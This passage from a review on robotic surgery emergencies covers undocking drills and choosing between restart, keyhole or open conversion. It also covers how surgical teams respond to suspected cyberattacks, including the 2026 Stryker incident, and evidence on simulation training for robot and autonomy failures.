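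*Early clinical evaluation of the Hugo robotic-assisted surgery (RAS)* reports that the robot's instruments often stopped because its arms were too close together, and moved again once the surgeon acknowledged the error on the console's touch pad. A team that didn't know this might remove a working robot.

### Mistakes that drills reveal

Teams often know the individual tasks but do them in the wrong order or get in each other's way. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* (Mahendran, Turpin and colleagues, 2024) describes 20 drills of conversion during prostate surgery. Poor task sequence accounted for 70% of the errors, and crowding and loss of sterility for 50%, so the categories evidently overlap. Drills with more errors also took longer.

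In Bludevich's study, neither of the two untrained teams discussed a plan for undocking, and one let go of the bleeding vessel while removing the instruments. In Hübler's first round, only two of six teams took the simple step of turning on the room lights, which surgeons usually keep off during robotic surgery.

Leadership is a particular weakness. Four-fifths of Ryan's panel wanted the console surgeon to lead, but the surgeon spends the first couple of minutes leaving the console, scrubbing and putting on a gown. Someone already at the table should lead until the surgeon arrives, and the anaesthetist should lead throughout a cardiac arrest.

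The team could assign undocking roles in the briefing before surgery. Fewer than half of Shakir's panel thought teams should do this, perhaps because emergency undocking is so rare. But assigning the roles takes less than a minute, and in many hospitals the staff change from one operation to the next. Only 55% thought a bedside assistant needed to know what belongs on the conversion tray. That seems too low, since an assistant who doesn't know the contents won't notice a missing clamp until the surgeon asks for it. Ryan's panel wanted the team to confirm aloud that the open and keyhole instruments were available before anyone detached a robotic arm.

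### What to put on the wall and what to memorise

Over 90% of Reddington's panel supported posting an undocking checklist in the operating room. Bludevich and colleagues also propose a poster, but argue that people must practise to learn to undock quickly and to repeat instructions back.

It is sensible for staff to memorise only what they must do in the first 30 seconds or with both hands occupied. Everyone should know the phrase that starts the procedure, their own first task, and the basic order: instruments out, arms off, cart away. The assistant and scrub nurse should also be able to find and use the release tool without reading instructions.

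The wall checklist can hold what people look up or forget under pressure:

- the numbers to call for a second surgeon, more nurses and blood
- who removes which arms, depending on where the assistant and scrub nurse stand
- gas off and table level for a cardiac arrest
- the contents and location of the open and keyhole sets
- the meaning of the fault lights, and how to move the cart without power

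The checklist for removing the robot should cover only the robot in the room, because the fault lights and the method of moving the cart may differ on another model. Someone with free hands, such as an anaesthetic nurse, should read it aloud.

### Restart, keyhole or open surgery

If the patient is stable, the team may have time to choose how to continue.

| Option | When it fits | What must be ready |
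|---|---|---|
| Restart the robot | No bleeding, and a fault that a restart could clear | Someone who knows the fault codes, and keyhole instruments in case it fails |
| Convert to keyhole surgery | The surgeon can still see and control the problem | A surgeon who can finish this way, an assistant, a hand-held camera and instruments |
| Convert to open surgery | Uncontrolled bleeding, no usable view, or nobody able to finish by keyhole | A surgeon who can finish this way, open instruments, suction, lighting and blood |

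On the da Vinci, a yellow or orange light means a fault that staff can clear on screen, and a red light means they need to restart the system. *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* recommends noting the error number, restarting, and converting if repeated restarts fail, but doesn't specify how many restarts to try. One restart with a time limit would be a prudent rule, because each further attempt keeps the patient under anaesthetic while the operation is stopped.

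The instruments can stay inside the patient while an Xi restarts. If a Hugo arm fails calibration, Swissmedic's *Arm Cart Calibration Guide* (2023) requires staff to restart the arm. Before recalibrating it, they must make sure it is not over the patient and has no instrument or port attached.

Restarting makes sense for a crashed program or a brief power failure. It will not correct an AI that has mistaken one duct for another, because the same program will load again. Even after a successful restart, the surgeon may have good reason not to trust the robot. A nurse quoted in *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI* described a power failure after which the robot restarted, but the surgeon converted to open surgery because the robot might still have been unstable.

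Finishing by keyhole surgery spares the patient a large incision and can use the existing trocars. *Emergency rollout and conversion procedures during the three-arm robotic open-thoracotomy-view approach* (Sakakura, Nakada and colleagues, 2021) describes taking the camera off its robotic arm and reinserting it by hand through another port while an assistant controls the bleeding. The surgeons choose keyhole surgery when a freely moving camera would be enough to manage the problem. They converted two of their 88 lung operations to keyhole surgery and none to open surgery, even though one of the two patients was bleeding from a branch of the pulmonary artery.

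Open surgery gives the best access, and Shehata and colleagues warn that delaying it increases blood loss and complications. They report that prompt emergency conversion to open surgery doesn't raise mortality, but Bludevich and colleagues cite a national analysis that linked conversion with more deaths. Surgeons convert many patients because they are bleeding, so conversion itself may not have caused the additional deaths.

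The console surgeon may not be the right person to finish the operation, whether by open or conventional keyhole surgery. In Wang's survey, 48% of respondents never used open surgery for prostate and kidney cancer, and 48% never used conventional keyhole surgery. Until console surgeons maintain both skills, a hospital needs a named colleague who has them and can arrive within minutes.

The team can also stop the operation early if nothing is left partly cut. Half of Wang's respondents said that if a patient had recovered from a cardiac arrest during kidney surgery, they would use the robot only to make sure the patient was stable and would not complete the operation, while 28% would carry on as planned. If the robot were compromised, the team would have to make that check by keyhole or open surgery.

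## Responding to a suspected cyberattack

A cyberattack on a surgical robot would leave the team with instruments inside a patient and a robot nobody can trust, as any other failure would. In the first few minutes, staff mostly need the takeover and undocking skills they would use for a fault. The response to an attack differs more afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to unplug the robot and whether the identical one next door is safe to use.

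### How likely an attack is

In 2015, researchers showed in a simulated setting that they could interfere with a research robot (Gordon, Ikoma and colleagues, *Protecting procedural care*, 2022). There appears to be no public record of a confirmed attack on a surgical robot during a patient's operation. *Cybersecurity is imperative in robotic arthroplasty* (Bagaria, Vaishya and colleagues, 2026), an editorial on joint-replacement robots, calls the likelihood of an attack directly altering surgery "extremely low" because surgeons remain in control and make further checks during the operation, and the robot stays within preset boundaries.

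That is probably right for the robots most hospitals use now, but the first reason weakens from level 2 upwards. The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a hospital would normally record a frozen arm as a malfunction and would not discover tampering unless somebody checked the robot's records for it.

An attack can also stop an operation without reaching the robot. Gordon and colleagues, one of whom works for Intuitive, point out that surgical robots depend on the hospital's power, on software updates and often on remote help from the manufacturer during an operation. Two attacks on robot manufacturers in March 2026 reached the companies' office systems but not the robots, and one of the attacks still delayed surgery.

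### The Stryker attack

On 11 March 2026, a cyberattack disrupted the internal Microsoft systems of Stryker, an American company that makes implants, hospital equipment and the Mako, a robotic arm for hip, knee and shoulder replacement. The surgeon guides the Mako's cutting tool while the arm keeps it within the planned area, which is level 1 autonomy. Cybersecurity Dive, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the hackers had remotely wiped laptops and phones, and that Stryker had told employees to disconnect from all networks and leave company devices switched off. A group called Handala claimed responsibility. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks believe the group is part of Iran's intelligence ministry.

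Stryker told hospitals the next day that the Mako was safe to use. In its *Customer Updates* (2026), the company explained that the Mako is not a connected device. Surgical plans can be transferred to it on encrypted flash drives, and automatic checks display an error if the uploaded plan does not match the expected one. Hospitals could use plans they had downloaded before the attack, or plan total and partial knee replacements on the robot without a connection.

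The attack still delayed some operations. It disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and Stryker acknowledged that hospitals had rescheduled some patient-specific cases planned for the week of 16 March because of shipping delays. Becker's, in *Stryker cyberattack delayed some orthopedic cases*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a man in Boston, already prepared for hip surgery, had to wait because a Stryker representative could not deliver the bone-graft kit. Sales representatives took orders by hand where they could. On 10 April, a month after the attack, Whooley (2026) reported in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* that the company's systems were working again.

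A robot, its supplies, its planning files and the company's support can fail separately. Keeping the Mako off the network protected the robot but did not ensure that implants would reach the hospital. A hospital that confirmed only that the robot was safe might still have prepared a patient for an operation that could not start.

Hospitals should also treat a manufacturer's first statements as provisional. In the first days, Stryker repeatedly said it had found no sign of malware. On 23 March, it reported that the attacker had used a malicious file to hide activity in its systems. The file could not spread, and investigators found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' systems, so the advice about the Mako did not change. But on the first day, when the company had barely begun to investigate, hospitals had to decide whether to keep operating. As late as May, Bagaria and colleagues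 repeated in an editorial that the incident involved no malware.

At the other company, Intuitive, an attacker used phishing (a deceptive message) to get into internal business applications. Intuitive (2026) said the attacker had obtained some customers' contact information and employee and corporate data. The da Vinci and the Ion, its robot for reaching the lungs, run on separate networks and were unaffected. Stolen contact details could still make a fake "technical support" call more convincing, so a team that needs help should call the manufacturer on a number it already has.

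### Why an attack looks like a fault

The American Society of Anesthesiologists writes in *Formation of an ASA Cybersecurity Task Force* that an attack might shut down a medical device, disable some of its functions, distort its screen or make it send wrong data to an alarm display. A worn part or a software bug can cause the same problems.

Faults are also far more common than attacks. The manufacturer's 2022 log of da Vinci operations includes roughly 45,000 with an alert, and nobody appears to have publicly linked any of them to an attack. A single frozen picture is almost certainly a fault. A team that stopped to investigate sabotage would usually waste the patient's time and would rarely find the answer in the operating room, because engineers generally need the robot's log files to identify the cause. MITRE's *Medical Device Cybersecurity Regional Preparedness and Response Companion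 Guide* (2022), written under contract to the FDA, recommends that hospitals collect and review such files, and ideally have someone who can interpret the error codes.

Some signs should make staff more suspicious:

- a ransom demand on a screen
- several unrelated devices failing at about the same time
- a surgical plan that differs from the one the surgeon approved
- a warning from the manufacturer or another hospital

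Even these should not change the first actions. Stopping the robot, freeing the tissue and removing the instruments protect the patient whether the cause is a faulty cable or an intruder, and the team can do all three before it knows which.

An attack changes how far the team can trust the other equipment in the room. When a cable in the robot wears out, the anaesthetic monitor is probably still correct. If someone has broken into the hospital's network, several screens could be wrong together, so agreement between two of them would prove little. Staff then need evidence that does not pass through the network, such as the position of the robot's arms seen from the table, a pulse felt by hand, or the amount of blood in the suction bottle. These checks take little effort, so teams may as well make them after any failure.

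### What clinicians did with hacked devices

No published simulation appears to have tested a surgical team with a hacked robot. The nearest evidence comes from emergency and intensive care.

In *Clinical Cybersecurity Training Through Novel High-Fidelity Simulations* (2019), Dameff, Selzer and colleagues ran three simulated emergencies, each led by one emergency physician. In the first, an infusion pump delivered several hours' worth of a heart drug in three minutes, and the patient's heart stopped. In the second, a hidden insulin pump kept lowering the blood sugar of a teenager hurt in a car crash. In the third, an implanted defibrillator shocked a conscious man every minute. The nurses, paramedics and students on each team knew about the hacked device, but the physician did not.

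All three physicians eventually found the right treatment. None suspected that someone had compromised the device, although the simulations took place at a conference on patient safety and cybersecurity. One said that assessing the technology was "not even on my radar". Three physicians are far too few to estimate how common this is, but the pattern makes sense, because treating the immediate problem worked for the patient they had. That approach would have failed the next patient, since the physician in the first scenario said they would have taken the same model of pump to the next room.

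*Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) tested a harder problem, in which the device gave false information and the right treatment was to do nothing. Each of 20 intensive care nurses looked after three patients, played by actors, on a simulated six-bed ward. One monitor after another showed dangerously low blood pressure, until all six were sounding alarms. The patients seemed well throughout, and a colleague who knew about the experiment gave hints.

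None of the 20 nurses rejected the readings during the first three monitor failures, which took about four minutes. By the end, 12 nurses had stopped trusting the monitors, and 10 of them planned to call technical support. Of the other eight, four stopped acting because they were uncertain and frustrated, and four kept giving harmful treatment. Three of the eight suspected a problem with one patient's monitor but did not consider that the whole system might be wrong.

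A cuff and stethoscope lay beside one of the beds, but only five nurses measured blood pressure by hand. One of them got a reading that contradicted the monitor and still could not decide to disregard the monitors. A course should therefore teach staff how to take a second reading and what to do if it disagrees with the first. For a robot, the rule could be to stop using it until someone has explained the disagreement.

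The 60% success rate probably overstates how often an operating-room team would succeed. All but one of the nurses received hints, and two of the three actors could say they felt fine, which an anaesthetised patient cannot. The nurses who succeeded talked more with their patients and colleague in the last phase. Willing and colleagues take this as a reason to train communication. They may be right, but the nurses might also have talked more because they had already noticed something was wrong.

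*Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation* (Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated cyberattack in which bedside devices still worked, but a single intensive care physician had to treat four patients without electronic records, laboratory results, imaging or the usual communication systems. The physician, who had previously worked through a real ransomware attack, managed all four patients but did not immediately identify a cyberattack as the cause.

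One of the four patients was bleeding after bowel surgery. The blood bank could not match blood for him, and his surgeon had to decide whether to operate without a scan. A surgical team that converted during a hospital-wide attack could easily face the same situation. The emergency numbers on the wall would not work either if the hospital's phones ran on the failed network, so the team needs a mobile phone or radio that works in the operating room, or someone who can go for help on foot.

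### The response in order

The sequence below is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it. It combines the takeover and undocking procedures, most of which come from level 0 robots, with general advice on medical devices.

1. Treat the patient. The anaesthetist checks the pulse and breathing directly, and the surgeon controls any bleeding before anyone discusses the cause.
2. Put the robot in a safe state, as in any takeover.
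3. Ask the technical team whether it is safe to disconnect the robot from the network.
4. Remove the robot and finish by other means, as after any other failure.
5. Isolate the robot. Once it is clear of the patient, staff disconnect it, label it and keep anyone else from using it.
6. Preserve the evidence. Someone photographs the screens, writes down the times and error codes, and keeps any flash drive that held the plan. The technical team copies the logs.
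7. Report it to the hospital's security staff and the manufacturer, and to the regulator where the law requires.
8. Check the other robots before their next patients.

The third step needs technical advice because disconnecting can do harm. Worried staff may mistake the cable between the console and the arms for a network cable, and pulling it out would take control away from the surgeon. In telesurgery, the network is the remote surgeon's only control link, so the local surgeon has to take over before the network is disconnected. Disconnecting may stop an intruder from sending further commands, but it will not repair software or a plan that the intruder has already altered.

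Even a device that works offline may lose functions. Stryker told hospitals that its devices for counting surgical sponges and measuring blood loss could run without Wi-Fi for up to 30 days, but would not send real-time notifications or connect to the patient's electronic record. The technical team should find out what each robot loses offline, and label its network cable, long before an emergency. If the surgical team can't reach someone who knows what the robot would lose within about a minute, they should remove it from the patient, and can disconnect it from the network afterwards.

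Restarting the robot, the usual response to a fault, may destroy evidence by clearing the error message and overwriting part of the log. It will also reload any altered software. Photographing the screen first takes a few seconds and is worth doing for every unexplained fault. If there are real signs of an attack, the team should not restart the robot on the patient. After moving the robot away, they should leave it switched on unless the technical team advises otherwise, because turning it off may erase information in memory.

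Dameff and colleagues argue that if one unit is compromised, others with the same weakness should be presumed compromised "until proven otherwise". Gordon and colleagues warn that an attack might affect several robots at once. But a hospital that stopped all its robots after every frozen picture would cancel many operations unnecessarily. A reasonable compromise is to phone the other operating rooms after any unexplained fault, and to take the other robots out of use only if there are signs of an attack or the same fault appears twice. If another robot is being used in an operation, its surgeon needs to know immediately, so they can bring the instruments to a safe point and decide whether to continue without the robot.

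MITRE suggests that hospitals in a region arrange to ask each other, "Are you seeing this?" If two hospitals see the same strange fault on the same morning, the faults probably have a common cause. That cause might be a faulty update rather than an attack, but either way both hospitals would have good reason to stop using the robot.

### Checks before the operation

Most of these checks can take place before the patient is asleep, when a problem costs only a delay.

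| Check | Who | What to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Software status | Clinical engineer, before the day's first case | The approved version is running, nobody has made an unexplained change, and the manufacturer has no unresolved security warning |
| Planning file | Surgeon | The name, side and date are right, the file is the approved version, and the plan agrees with the original scan |
| Contact numbers | Circulating nurse | Printed numbers for the technical team, security staff and manufacturer, and another way to reach them if the phones fail |
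| Loss of service | Whole team, in the briefing | Implants and kits are in the building, conventional instruments are ready, and someone present can finish without the robot |

Bagaria and colleagues want surgeons to routinely confirm that nobody has altered the planning file, for instance with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Surgeons are unlikely to compare codes by hand for long, so the robot should do it and display the result. The codes will still match if the plan already contained a mistake when the software computed the original code, or if the plan belongs to another patient, so the surgeon also has to compare the plan with the scan. That comparison matters more for a level 3 bone-milling robot than for the Mako, because the surgeon is not holding the level 3 robot's tool when it starts to cut in the wrong place.

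Backup plans can fail because of small oversights. MITRE describes a hospital that planned to fall back on paper records but had not made sure it had enough paper for a long outage. Similarly, a robotic surgery team could plan to switch to conventional keyhole surgery, only to find that the instruments are away being sterilised. MITRE also recommends that hospitals buying a device ask the manufacturer to commit to joining their cybersecurity exercises. One exercise should cover an outage lasting weeks, like Stryker's, in which the hospital has to decide which patients can have conventional surgery, which can wait and which should go elsewhere.

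## Whether simulation prepares teams for autonomy failures

Teams that practise removing a robot in a simulator generally get faster at it. Nobody appears to have tested whether simulation helps surgeons notice when an autonomous robot goes wrong and take over in time. The published trials use level 0 robots, which have no autonomy, and nearly all the trials start the emergency with an obvious sign, such as heavy bleeding or an alarm.

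### Four outcomes to keep apart

A course might make people more confident, improve their performance in the simulator, improve their performance in real operations, or reduce harm to patients. A good result on one of these is often weak evidence about the next.

Confidence is the easiest outcome to measure and probably the least useful. *Developing and implementing an emergency robotic undocking protocol at a community hospital* reports that teams became much faster after in-situ simulation (a drill held in the real operating room with the staff who work there), but their median questionnaire scores for knowledge, confidence and teamwork did not change. A hospital that relied on those scores would have concluded that the drills did nothing. It is more dangerous when confidence rises without skill, because surgeons who wrongly feel ready see no reason to practise further.

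Most studies measure performance in the simulator by counting seconds, steps and mistakes. Some evidence suggests that improvements in routine skills carry over to real operations. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023) lists a randomised trial from 2002 in which virtual-reality training improved performance in the operating room, and one from 2007 in which it reduced residents' errors during their first ten keyhole gallbladder removals. But those residents used their new skills straight away. A surgeon might not need to take over from a failing robot until years after the course, and researchers would have to observe a great many operations to see it happen.

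Patient harm is even harder to study. If one operation in 1,000 involved a harmful autonomy failure and training halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 operations in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers therefore measure something they expect to affect harm. Hübler and colleagues timed how long teams took to start chest compressions, citing data in which survival rose from 14.7% to 17.1% when resuscitation began within two minutes. This is a sensible measure, but all 18 drills met the two-minute limit, including those before any training, and the slowest took 106 seconds. So the survival figures can't show that the training would save lives at that hospital.

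### Making a robot fail on purpose

To practise for a failure, a team needs a simulator that can produce one on demand. Li and colleagues did this by injecting faults into RAVEN II, a level 0 research robot. The trainee's hand controls drive the real robot and a simulated copy of it at the same time. A separate program corrupts the commands to the real robot's motors after the robot's own software has finished its safety checks, so the checks don't block the fault. The simulated copy still receives the correct commands and shows where the arm should be.

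Li and colleagues reviewed almost 1,500 accident reports on the da Vinci and chose three kinds of event to recreate: a robot that stops but can recover, a robot that stops for good, and an arm that jumps. The team can restart a robot that has stopped temporarily, but has to convert or postpone the operation if it has stopped for good. If an arm jumps, the surgeon should either slow down or release the pedal that connects the hand controls to the robot, then call for technical help.

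Every eight seconds, the program overrode the command to the robot's shoulder joint for 0.3 seconds to produce a jump. The arm fell behind its intended position, and the controller drove it hard to catch up. The arm jumped four times before the robot stopped itself. Li and colleagues note that operators may not notice such brief jumps, or may take them for their own mistakes. The researchers therefore made the hand controls push back whenever the real and simulated arms were more than 3 mm apart.

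Some of these warnings would probably be false, because the two arms differed by about 2.4 mm on average even when nothing was wrong. A trainee could also learn to wait for a push that the hospital's robot does not provide. Trainers could use the warning in the first few runs and then switch it off. Li and colleagues tested whether the simulator reproduced the faults and warned the operator promptly, but not whether trainees got better at handling faults.

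Corrupting motor commands is also the wrong way to imitate most autonomy failures. It makes the arm jerk, whereas a robot that has misidentified a duct moves smoothly towards the wrong one. Trainers would need to inject the fault before the motor commands are generated, when the robot selects its next action. With a robot like *SRT-H*, whose upper network issues short written instructions, they could replace "clip the duct" with an instruction to clip something else. The lower network might not carry out that instruction convincingly, since it learned from demonstrations of the correct task.

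A cheaper option is to have an experienced surgeon control the instruments from a second console while the trainee believes the robot is working alone. Researchers who study how people use computers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment. It needs no autonomous robot, and the hidden surgeon can make any mistake at any moment. But a human's movements may look different from a robot's, so trainees might learn to spot the wrong signs. Trainers would also have to explain the deception afterwards.

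### A checklist for common faults

Desir and colleagues ran a randomised trial of their checklist for common malfunctions of the da Vinci Xi. Thirty-one residents and attending surgeons (fully trained specialists) handled simulated faults using either the checklist or conventional methods. The checklist group resolved the third fault 43% faster and reported a lower workload on most parts of a standard questionnaire, as well as more confidence about handling malfunctions in real surgery.

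Random allocation makes this trial better evidence than most of the drill studies, because both groups faced the same faults and had the same chance to improve with practice. The 43% figure was the largest gain for any one fault, so the usual benefit is probably smaller. Participants had the aid in front of them, so the trial provides no evidence about what they would remember without it, or months later.

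A list of common malfunctions helps someone who already knows the robot has malfunctioned. If the robot is approaching the wrong tube and displays no error, the surgeon has nothing to look up. Checklists could still help after a takeover, when the team has stopped the robot and needs to remember which instruments and tissue to check.

### Drills for removing the robot

Several groups have trained people to undock the robot in an emergency and then tested them again. All the results below come from level 0 robots.

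Ballas and colleagues trained 21 gynaecological surgeons and residents in emergency undocking, using a da Vinci Si attached to a model torso with a bleeding vessel. Stand-ins played the rest of the team and followed the surgeon's instructions. After the first drill, each participant had a debriefing and hands-on practice, then studied written material. Four weeks later, the average time from recognising the need to undock to opening the abdomen had fallen from 139 to 89 seconds.

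Participants' confidence rose more than their performance. The median confidence score rose from 40 to 61.5 out of 75, a gain of 29 percentage points. The median number of critical actions completed rose from four to five out of seven, a gain of 14 points, so a typical participant still missed two. Participants knew that the course was about undocking quickly, and the one surgeon who graded their actions knew which drills came after the training. Nobody booked the extra practice sessions that Ballas and colleagues offered.

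*Design and Implementation of an Emergency Undocking Curriculum for Robotic Surgery* (Cubillos, Rappold and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation closer to the problem of a compromised robot. Five teams removed a tumour from beside a major vessel in a soft model with simulated blood flow. While each team was tying off the tumour's blood supply, the researchers remotely triggered heavy bleeding and a robot fault that the team could not clear. The teams then completed an online module and repeated the emergency. On the second attempt, they undocked 40 seconds faster, lost 500 ml less simulated blood and made 17 checklist errors, down from 38.

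Six months later, knowledge scores had fallen by 4.8 points after an initial gain of 37.5, and confidence had not fallen. Neither change was statistically significant. This is encouraging, but a study of five teams could easily miss a moderate loss, and teams that remember the steps may no longer be able to perform them quickly.

In the 20 prostate-surgery drills described in *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, teams cut their conversion time by 55.2%. The researchers also reorganised the operating room and defined everyone's role after the first drill, so some of the gain may have come from a better layout, which would help untrained staff too. This gives hospitals a good reason to run drills even if people forget what they learned, because layout improvements, such as moving a trolley out of the way, are lasting.

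### Bleeding during lung surgery

*Emergent robotic surgery conversions* is the only one of these drill studies that compared trained teams with separate untrained ones. Two teams had no training in the new emergency checklists, two practised in a simulation centre for about two hours, and two attended an interactive video session of about an hour. Two weeks later, the four trained teams faced an emergency in the operating room, using a model with a pig's lungs and beating heart. The surgeon deliberately cut the pulmonary artery, and the scenario then progressed to a cardiac arrest.

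The untrained teams completed an average of 22.5 of 25 critical steps, and the trained teams 24.75. The difference had a p-value of 0.08, which the researchers counted as significant by setting their threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. They said they did this because the sample was small.

The study has larger problems than the threshold. The researchers chose the critical steps after watching the untrained teams, so the list was more likely to include mistakes those teams had made. The trained teams also had the checklists in the room during the test. Three surgeons each led two teams that had the same type of preparation, so differences between the groups could be due to the surgeons.

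The times were inconsistent. Trained teams took an average of 42 seconds to detach and stow the robot's arms, compared with 130 for untrained teams, but the two untrained teams' times were 214 and 46 seconds. Trained teams were slower to remove the instruments, averaging 243 seconds compared with 160. They may have been more careful, or the difference may have been due to chance.

The teams that practised completed all 25 steps, and those that watched the video averaged 24.5. A hospital short of time could reasonably start with the video to teach the order of the steps. But two teams per method are too few to establish that the methods are equally good, and a video is unlikely to teach someone to free a jammed instrument.

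### Cardiac arrest, retested after three to five months

Hübler's study has the best evidence on whether teams' performance lasts. Six teams of six people each did a cardiac-arrest drill in their own operating rooms, half with a da Vinci Xi and half with a Hugo. After a debriefing that introduced the five-item flowchart, they repeated the drill the same day. Three to five months later, the researchers held an unannounced third drill with reshuffled teams, though everyone had done the same number of rounds.

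| Average per drill | Before training | Same day, after debriefing | 3–5 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest to start of undocking | 18.5 s | 12.8 s | 7.2 s |
| Undocking itself | 29.7 s | 30.0 s | 33.0 s |
| Arrest to chest compressions | 58.2 s | 46.8 s | 31.8 s |
| Flowchart items completed, out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Teams began sooner and organised themselves better, but they did not get faster at handling the robot. For example, the share that properly communicated the emergency rose from 33% to 83%. Better organisation is useful for autonomy failures because, after a takeover, the team also has to speak up and divide the work quickly.

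However, the improvement in time to compressions is less certain than it appears from the averages. Without the 106-second drill, the first-round average would be about 49 seconds, close to the 47 seconds after the debriefing. Most of the remaining gain appeared between the second and third rounds, when staff worked as usual for months with no further drills in the study.

Part of that gain came from starting compressions before the robot was fully detached, which the researchers advise against. All three Hugo teams did so in the third round, after no team had in the second.

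### Practice effects and missing controls

Hübler and colleagues compare their result with two earlier studies of training for cardiac arrest. Huser's teams cut the time to compressions from 71 to 25 seconds, and Patki's from 101 to 48. *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team* also cites simulation training in Brazil that improved communication, coordination and undocking time. With so many gains in the same direction, the improvement is probably real, but these studies do not establish how much of it comes from the teaching.

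People usually do better the second time they face the same problem, even without teaching, as drivers did in the takeover studies. A team that has already seen the simulated patient's heart stop knows what to watch for and where the light switch is. Ballas, Cubillos and Hübler had no group that repeated the drill without the debriefing or flowchart, so they could not measure how much repetition alone helped.

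The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the samples were small. Based on Hübler's published averages and standard deviations, the plausible improvement between the first and third rounds ranges from about zero to 54 seconds. A hospital deciding whether to pay for annual drills would want a more precise estimate.

One trial with a better design may never have produced a public result. According to Syfrah, it was to take place at Orsi Academy, a surgical training centre in Belgium (registration number NCT06147128). The plan was to teach 48 residents with no experience of emergency robotic undocking to convert to open surgery after a simulated vessel injury. All would take the same online course, and one group would then have conventional teaching from an expert. The other three groups would have proficiency-based progression, in which a learner moves on only after reaching a measured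 standard. One of these groups would use it for technical skills, one for non-technical skills such as communication, and one for both.

Comparing these groups would separate the effect of the method from that of taking any course. The trial was due to finish in January 2024, but the registry lists its status as unknown and no results appear to be available. Even a clear result would apply only to bleeding during surgery with a level 0 robot.

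### No trial of taking over from an autonomous robot

No published trial appears to have trained surgeons to take over from an autonomous robot and then tested whether they got better at it. Studies of autonomous assistance mostly measure how well the assistance works. In the studies Colan and colleagues reviewed, for example, one team found that an automatic camera shortened a task by about 25%, and another found that users were most confident when the camera moved by itself. Higher confidence in the robot does not necessarily help users notice when it fails.

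*Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model* examined needle positioning in a model eye. Expert surgeons and novices operated by hand or controlled a robot, with and without assistance. The researchers measured the experts' performance and workload and the novices' learning curves, and they tested fully autonomous positioning in a separate experiment. The results could help a designer choose how much to automate, but they would not help a trainer teach surgeons to take over from a robot.

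The gap exists partly because few surgeons yet need this training for soft-tissue operations. *From the operating room to the cloud*, a review from October 2026, describes autonomous surgery as still mainly preclinical. But *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* argues that clinicians will have to learn how such systems fail, how far to rely on them and when to take over.

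The existing drills are still relevant once the surgeon has decided to remove the robot. Faster undocking, clear roles and the habit of calling for help early should carry over well.

The drills provide almost no evidence about what comes before that decision. In Ballas's drill a vessel started to bleed, in Hübler's a monitor showed the heart's rhythm collapsing, and in the lung-surgery drills the surgeon had cut the artery on purpose. None of them required the surgeon to spot one wrong movement among many correct ones, or to take control of an instrument halfway through closing a clip, so a team could score full marks in all of them and still fail to stop a robot from cutting the main bile duct.

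### What pilots' training adds about surprise

Aviation has a longer history of training people for rare failures, and some of its experiments test the effect of surprise. In one, 20 airline pilots practised recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, under predictable conditions, then faced both expected and unexpected stalls. They had significantly more difficulty following parts of the recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected. Surgeons would therefore probably take longer to respond to an unexpected failure in an operation than to one in an announced drill.

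Another experiment tested whether less predictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulator at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The researchers told one group exactly what would fail and had them repeat the same versions in blocks. They told the other group only that something would go wrong, revealed the cause after the first attempt, and kept changing the type of failure, its timing and the wind.

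All 20 pilots then flew from an unfamiliar airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder mostly stopped working. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten whose practice had been predictable. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

The unpredictable group had been slower to identify failures during practice, so an instructor comparing the two courses at that stage could easily have chosen the worse one. This suggests that surgical courses should not be judged by how smoothly the last practice run goes, and that trainers should be willing to let people struggle with a failure before explaining it.

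In another test, the airspeed display gradually began to read too low, a failure that neither group had practised. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the problem or how well they understood it. The unpredictable practice had prepared pilots for new combinations of related failures, but not for surprises in general. A surgeon who has practised with many kinds of clipping error might therefore recognise a new one but still be unprepared for a frozen picture.

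The effect may not be the same size in surgery. The researchers tested only 20 pilots, moved three of them between groups to balance experience, and ran the test in the same session as the practice. The pilots were also flying by hand when the failures occurred, so they had to keep control of an aircraft they could feel turning, whereas a supervising surgeon has to notice a silent error and then take control. Each pilot worked alone, while a surgeon has a bedside team to direct. Varied practice probably does prepare surgical teams better for new problems, but nobody appears to have compared predictable and unpredictable drills for robotic surgery.

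Surprise is also different from startle, the physical and emotional jolt caused by something sudden and threatening. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026), 26 pilots flew eight scenarios while pressing a button to classify spoken numbers as odd or even. Pilots who reported being more startled by an event responded more slowly to the numbers afterwards, but surprise had no significant link with response speed. The ratings were self-reported, so this does not prove that startle caused the slowing. It is consistent, though, with research published by the European aviation regulator EASA, according to which startled pilots may drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

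A burst artery or an arm that suddenly jerks could startle a surgeon. The surgeon might first think to hold their hands still, as on a level 0 robot, so surgeons should practise the stop command until it is automatic. A robot drifting towards the wrong tube would not startle the surgeon, so training time for that failure is better spent on learning to notice the drift.

### Announced and unannounced drills

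Announced drills help teams learn the steps of an emergency response, because people can prepare, ask questions and repeat difficult parts. But they are a poor test of whether a team would recognise an emergency, because everyone arrives expecting one.

"Unannounced" drills can also give teams some warning. Hübler's teams learned that they were about to do a resuscitation drill only when they entered the operating room for the first round, but then little happened for four to five minutes before the arrest. Such a drill tests whether people can organise themselves without preparation. However, the teams already knew what kind of emergency was coming, and anyone who finds a mannequin on the operating table will expect something to go wrong.

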